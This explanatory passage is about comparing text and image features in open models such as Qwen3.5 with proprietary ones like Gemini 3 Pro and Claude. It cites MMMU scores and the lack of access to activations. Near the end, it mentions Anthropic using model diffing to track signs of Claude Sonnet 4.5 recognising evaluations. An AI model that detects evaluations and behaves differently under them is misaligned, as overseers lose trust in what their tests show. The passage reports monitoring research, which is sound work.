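In Alibaba Cloud's own tests, the 397-billion-parameter model came close to the proprietary models of early 2026 on questions about images. It scored 85.0 on MMMU, which tests university subjects with pictures, compared with 87.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. Similar scores are a reason to study open models of this size, but they don't show that open and proprietary models have similar features.

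Undisclosed training is another obstacle, though researchers do know Qwen3.5's layers and vocabulary, and how images enter the model. They don't know these things about Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, so they can't tell which open model is the best comparison.

The lack of access to activations matters most. Qwen3.5-Plus belongs to the same series as the open models, but Alibaba Cloud offers it as a hosted service that returns only answers, so customers don't have the activations they would need to apply a feature dictionary.

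Developers don't have this problem with their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to track how signs that the model recognises evaluations emerged during training. A developer could compare text and image features in the same way and publish the match rates without releasing any weights.
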